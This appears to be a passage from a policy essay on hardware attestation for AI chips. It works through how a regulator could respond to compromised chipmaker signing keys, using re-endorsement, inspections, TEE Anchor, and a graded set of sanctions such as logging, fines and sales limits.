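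Misconduct is also harder to detect. Without a public log, outsiders have to estimate how many chips exist from revenue, prices and company statements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its ranges span about a factor of two. Its figures for Nvidia are the most reliable, but its range for H100 and H200 sales in the third quarter of 2024 still runs from 676,000 to 930,000, which is too wide to reveal a few hundred forged identities.

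### One factory in doubt

A regulator rarely has to reject all of a maker's chips at once. Suppose it has registered 1,000,000 chips from one maker, 250,000 from each of four factories. Each factory signs chip certificates with the key of its own intermediate certificate. The maker reports that someone may have had access to one factory's signing key since June 1. That factory has certified 60,000 of the registered chips since then.

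The regulator decides to inspect every chip it stops trusting. An inspector disconnects a machine from outside networks, sends each of its chips a random number and checks the signed reply. At 200 chips a day, the inspector has less than two and a half minutes for each, so the chips have to be close together and the test has to be mostly automatic.

| What the regulator rejects | Chips affected | Price at $25,000 each | Inspector-days | Time for 50 inspectors |
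|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's root certificate | 1,000,000 | $25 billion | 5,000 | 100 working days |
| The factory's intermediate certificate | 250,000 | $6.25 billion | 1,250 | 25 working days |
| Only the factory's certificates since June 1 | 60,000 | $1.5 billion | 300 | 6 working days |

Owners would lose money if they had to switch off the affected chips in the meantime. A $25,000 chip that lasts five years loses about $14 of its value per day, so a million idle chips would cost their owners almost $14 million a day, while 60,000 would cost about $0.8 million.

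The cheapest option is safe only if the regulator can tell when each certificate was made. A thief with the signing key could backdate certificates, so the date that counts should be when each identity entered the regulator's register or a public log. Chips made in May but registered in July would then also need an inspection. The regulator should also choose the cut-off cautiously, because the first sign of a break-in may come weeks afterward, as it did at DigiNotar.

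Inspecting a random sample would be quicker and could reveal fraud, but it wouldn't show which of the identities that weren't inspected were false. If 60 of the 60,000 identities were forged, about 2,900 random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and would take 15 inspector-days instead of 300.

An honest maker could avoid most of this work. The suspect key belongs to the factory, and the chips' own keys may still be sound. The maker could create a new signing key, compare the 250,000 public keys with its production records, and sign new certificates for those that match. Verifiers could download these certificates without anyone moving the chips, and inspectors would have to check only the identities missing from the records. This would be almost as easy as replacing website certificates. It wouldn't help if the regulator suspected the maker itself, because trusting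 the new certificates would still mean trusting the maker.

### Could somebody else vouch for the chips?

Another organisation could certify the key a chip already has, which is called re-endorsement. The Open Compute Project's draft specification, whose contributors include engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom, describes how:

1. The organisation sends the chip a random number and asks for a certificate request.
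2. The chip returns the request, which contains the public key, and signs it together with the random number. It can sign with a key that the maker has already endorsed.
3. The organisation checks that signature and any other evidence it has, then signs its own certificate for the chip's key.
4. The chip stores the new certificate alongside the maker's. A verifier can ask for whichever one it trusts.

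The organisation has to trust the maker's certificates only when it signs. If someone steals the maker's signing key a year later, verifiers can still rely on the organisation's certificate for the chips already in place. The draft also allows several organisations to certify the same chip, so an American and a European regulator could each use their own root.

A regulator would therefore do best to re-endorse chips as they arrive, while it still trusts the maker. In the example, the 5,000 inspector-days of work would occupy about eight inspectors if spread over three years of deliveries. If the regulator waited for a scandal, it would need 50 inspectors for 100 days and would have only the disputed certificates to start from.

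The draft's parts on installing certificates and on confidential computing are still blank, and it leaves revocation to other standards. The hardware also has to accept outside certificates, and some of Nvidia's security chips don't. A regulator could keep its own certificates in a database instead, but verifiers would need software that uses the database.

OpenTitan is an open-source design for security chips. Its *Device Attestation* document describes a more flexible arrangement, in which each chip has one identity from its maker and another for its current owner. When a chip changes hands, it generates a new owner identity, which the new owner can certify under its own root. OpenTitan also lets a maker list its chips' public keys in a registry instead of using a certificate chain. If a regulator ran such a registry, it could remove one chip without affecting any others.

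The chips' owner could do the re-endorsing most cheaply because it has the chips at hand, but a regulator can't rely on the word of the company it is supervising. The regulator's own inspectors would be a safer choice. Several countries could also share one body so that each doesn't have to repeat the work, if they could agree on who would run it.

### What TEE Anchor adds

*TEE Anchor*, a September 2026 proposal from the Japanese company Acompany, addresses the question of who looks after a machine. In 2025, researchers showed that a device inserted between a server's memory modules and their slots could extract secrets from protected processors, including, on some Intel processors, the key that signs attestations. Such attacks require physical access to the machine, so a customer might want proof that its data is on a server in a well-guarded data centre.

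The data centre's operator first checks the evidence endorsed by the maker, reads the processor's permanent identifier, and signs a certificate for that identifier under its own root. A verifier later checks the maker's certificates as usual, then confirms that the operator has certified the same identifier. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. If the operator sells the machine or finds a problem, it can also revoke its certificate immediately, without waiting for the maker.

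The proposal works with existing Intel and AMD processors and should work with Arm's, though its tests of Arm's system used an emulator. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one aimed at cloud providers. *TEE Anchor* does not cover AI accelerators, but the same method could presumably use the identifier in a GPU's certificate.

For a regulator, the main advantage would be a second party's signature and the power to withdraw it. But *TEE Anchor* certifies an identifier, not a key, because some processors' signing keys change with every security update, so each check still relies on the maker's root to show which key belongs to which identifier. Someone with the maker's signing key could certify a new key for an identifier the operator had approved. If the regulator rejected the maker's root, the check would fail at the first step. The Open Compute design is more useful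 here because its certificate covers the key itself.

*TEE Anchor* also assumes that an attacker can't get at the operator's machines, but a regulator may suspect the operator itself.

### Copied keys

None of these schemes can make a copied key safe. An inspector could test an H100 and correctly certify its key, but if the maker had given the customer a copy of that key, an ordinary computer could still impersonate the chip, now using the regulator's own certificate.

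Re-endorsement therefore addresses doubts about the maker's signatures. If the regulator instead doubts that the chips' private keys are secret, the chips need new keys. Estonia's identity cards could generate new keys, but there is no known way to replace the key in an H100's fuses.

Newer designs could offer better protection if someone copied a chip's factory secret. The Open Compute draft describes how Caliptra, the open-source identity design, can derive an additional key from the factory secret and a secret random value that the owner puts in the chip's fuses when it arrives. Someone who had copied only the factory secret couldn't work out the additional key. A regulator would want its own inspectors to add the random value, so that the owner didn't know it either. OpenTitan's chips make a new secret for each owner, and the factory never sees it.

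Both approaches make a stolen or secretly copied factory database much less useful, but they still depend on the maker having built the chip as described. In OpenTitan, firmware signed by the maker resets the owner's secret, and a dishonest maker could write firmware that leaked the new secret or chose a predictable one.

### From logging to sales limits

Total distrust would do so much damage that a chipmaker might not believe a regulator would go through with it. A series of smaller sanctions would be a more credible threat.

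| Sanction | Who bears the cost? | Would the regulator carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory logging of new chips | Mostly the maker, and not much | Very likely |
| Fines | The maker | Likely, if it can prove a breach |
| An independent key operator | The maker, through extra work and delays | Likely only if it has power over the factories |
| Inspection in place of attestation | Owners, and whoever pays the inspectors | Likely, if it already has inspectors |
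| Refusal of new models | The maker and its future customers | Likely in a large market |
| Limits on all sales | The maker, its customers and the wider economy | Unlikely, except in an extreme case |

A good first step for the regulator is to make logging compulsory, as Google did with Symantec. If the rule applied only to new chips, it would place no burden on owners and very little on an honest maker.

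Fines avoid harming chip owners, but they would have to be very large. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in about $1.2 billion a day, which is more than the $1 billion fine that ZTE agreed to pay in 2018. If a false endorsement were worth $1 billion to a chipmaker and a regulator had a 10% chance of detecting and punishing it, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make cheating unprofitable. A court would want strong evidence before approving a fine that large.

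An independent operator could take over the maker's signing keys, much as Google proposed for Symantec. The operator's staff would run the signing equipment in each factory and certify a key only after testing the chip. This would deal with stolen signing keys and surplus certificates, but not necessarily with copied device keys. Websites generate their own keys, so Symantec's replacement didn't need to check where they came from. An operator in a chip factory would be certifying keys produced by the maker's own design and equipment, so it would need the right to examine both.

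Physical inspection would cost little compared with the chips, even though it sounds like the most burdensome substitute. At 200 chips a day, inspecting a million chips four times a year would take 20,000 inspector-days, or about 90 people working 220 days each. If each inspector cost $200,000 a year, the program would cost $18 million a year, less than 0.1% of what the chips cost. At only 50 chips a day, it would cost $73 million. The regulator would know less between visits, and the visits would interrupt the chips' owners. However, a regulator with trained inspectors could reject a maker's certificates without losing track of the chips. That would make its other threats more believable, much as rival authorities made it easier for browsers to drop Symantec.

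Refusing new models comes closest to a browser's distrust-after date. The regulator keeps accepting chips already in use but won't register the maker's next model until the maker meets the regulator's conditions. No one has to switch off any chips, and the maker loses future sales, which it cares about more than chips it has already sold. Huxiu notes that Nvidia updates its designs almost every year, so the regulator could use this threat regularly. The regulator should announce its conditions before companies place their orders. Otherwise, buyers who had planned data centres around the new chip would join the maker in opposing the delay.

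Even a large market has less leverage over Nvidia while chips are scarce. A country that accounts for 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue buys almost $11 billion worth of equipment a quarter, but if it refused new chips, Nvidia could sell much of that equipment to somebody else. The country's AI companies would have to make do with older chips while their foreign competitors got the new ones.

A limit on all sales would hurt the maker most, but it would also harm others the most. BIS did something comparable to ZTE, but American industry didn't depend on ZTE's phones and network equipment. A ban on the main supplier of AI chips would hurt hospitals, banks and government offices that use AI, so a regulator would probably look for a reason to lift it quickly.

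### Can legal force make up for weak leverage?

Browser makers can only refuse a certificate. A regulator with the right laws could search a factory, demand documents, question employees under oath and prosecute those who lied. It could therefore punish a chipmaker without rejecting its chips. Supporters of this approach can point to water companies, whose customers usually can't switch supplier either. Governments still inspect and fine these companies, and can put a failing one under new management, much as the Dutch state took over the management of DigiNotar.

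Legal powers are a good answer to the claim that only a relying party that can credibly threaten distrust can discipline an issuer. They would be especially useful for detecting false endorsements, since an auditor with access to a factory can see far more than an outsider reading certificates. They would also make the milder sanctions enforceable, because a chipmaker could ignore a request to log its chips but not a law with heavy daily penalties.

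The weakness is that the government has to be willing to use its powers. Unlike a water company, a chipmaker could threaten to serve another country first. A government that sees AI as a race with its rivals may hesitate to disrupt its main chip supplier, even if the law allows it. The supplier's customers and shareholders, and perhaps the armed forces, would ask for leniency. Browser makers gave Symantec extra months, though they depended on it far less than a government would on its main chip supplier.

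Jurisdiction is the other difficulty. Three American companies, Nvidia, Google and Amazon, designed the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power. The United States can summon their executives and inspect their offices, so its main problem is that it depends on them. A European regulator would also depend on them, and it couldn't enter Nvidia's headquarters or a factory in Asia without the local government's consent. It would also have to consider that the US government might order an American company to sign something false and keep quiet about it.

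China has more alternatives. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of China's market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Chinese officials could reject Nvidia's keys with less disruption than most other governments could, though American export controls are a large part of the reason. But an American or European regulator that wanted to check Huawei's chips would have no legal power over the company that certified them, and could threaten few of its sales.

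A European regulator could make access for its auditors a condition of selling chips in Europe. If Nvidia refused, either Europe would have to do without Nvidia's newest chips or the regulator would have to accept certificates it couldn't check.
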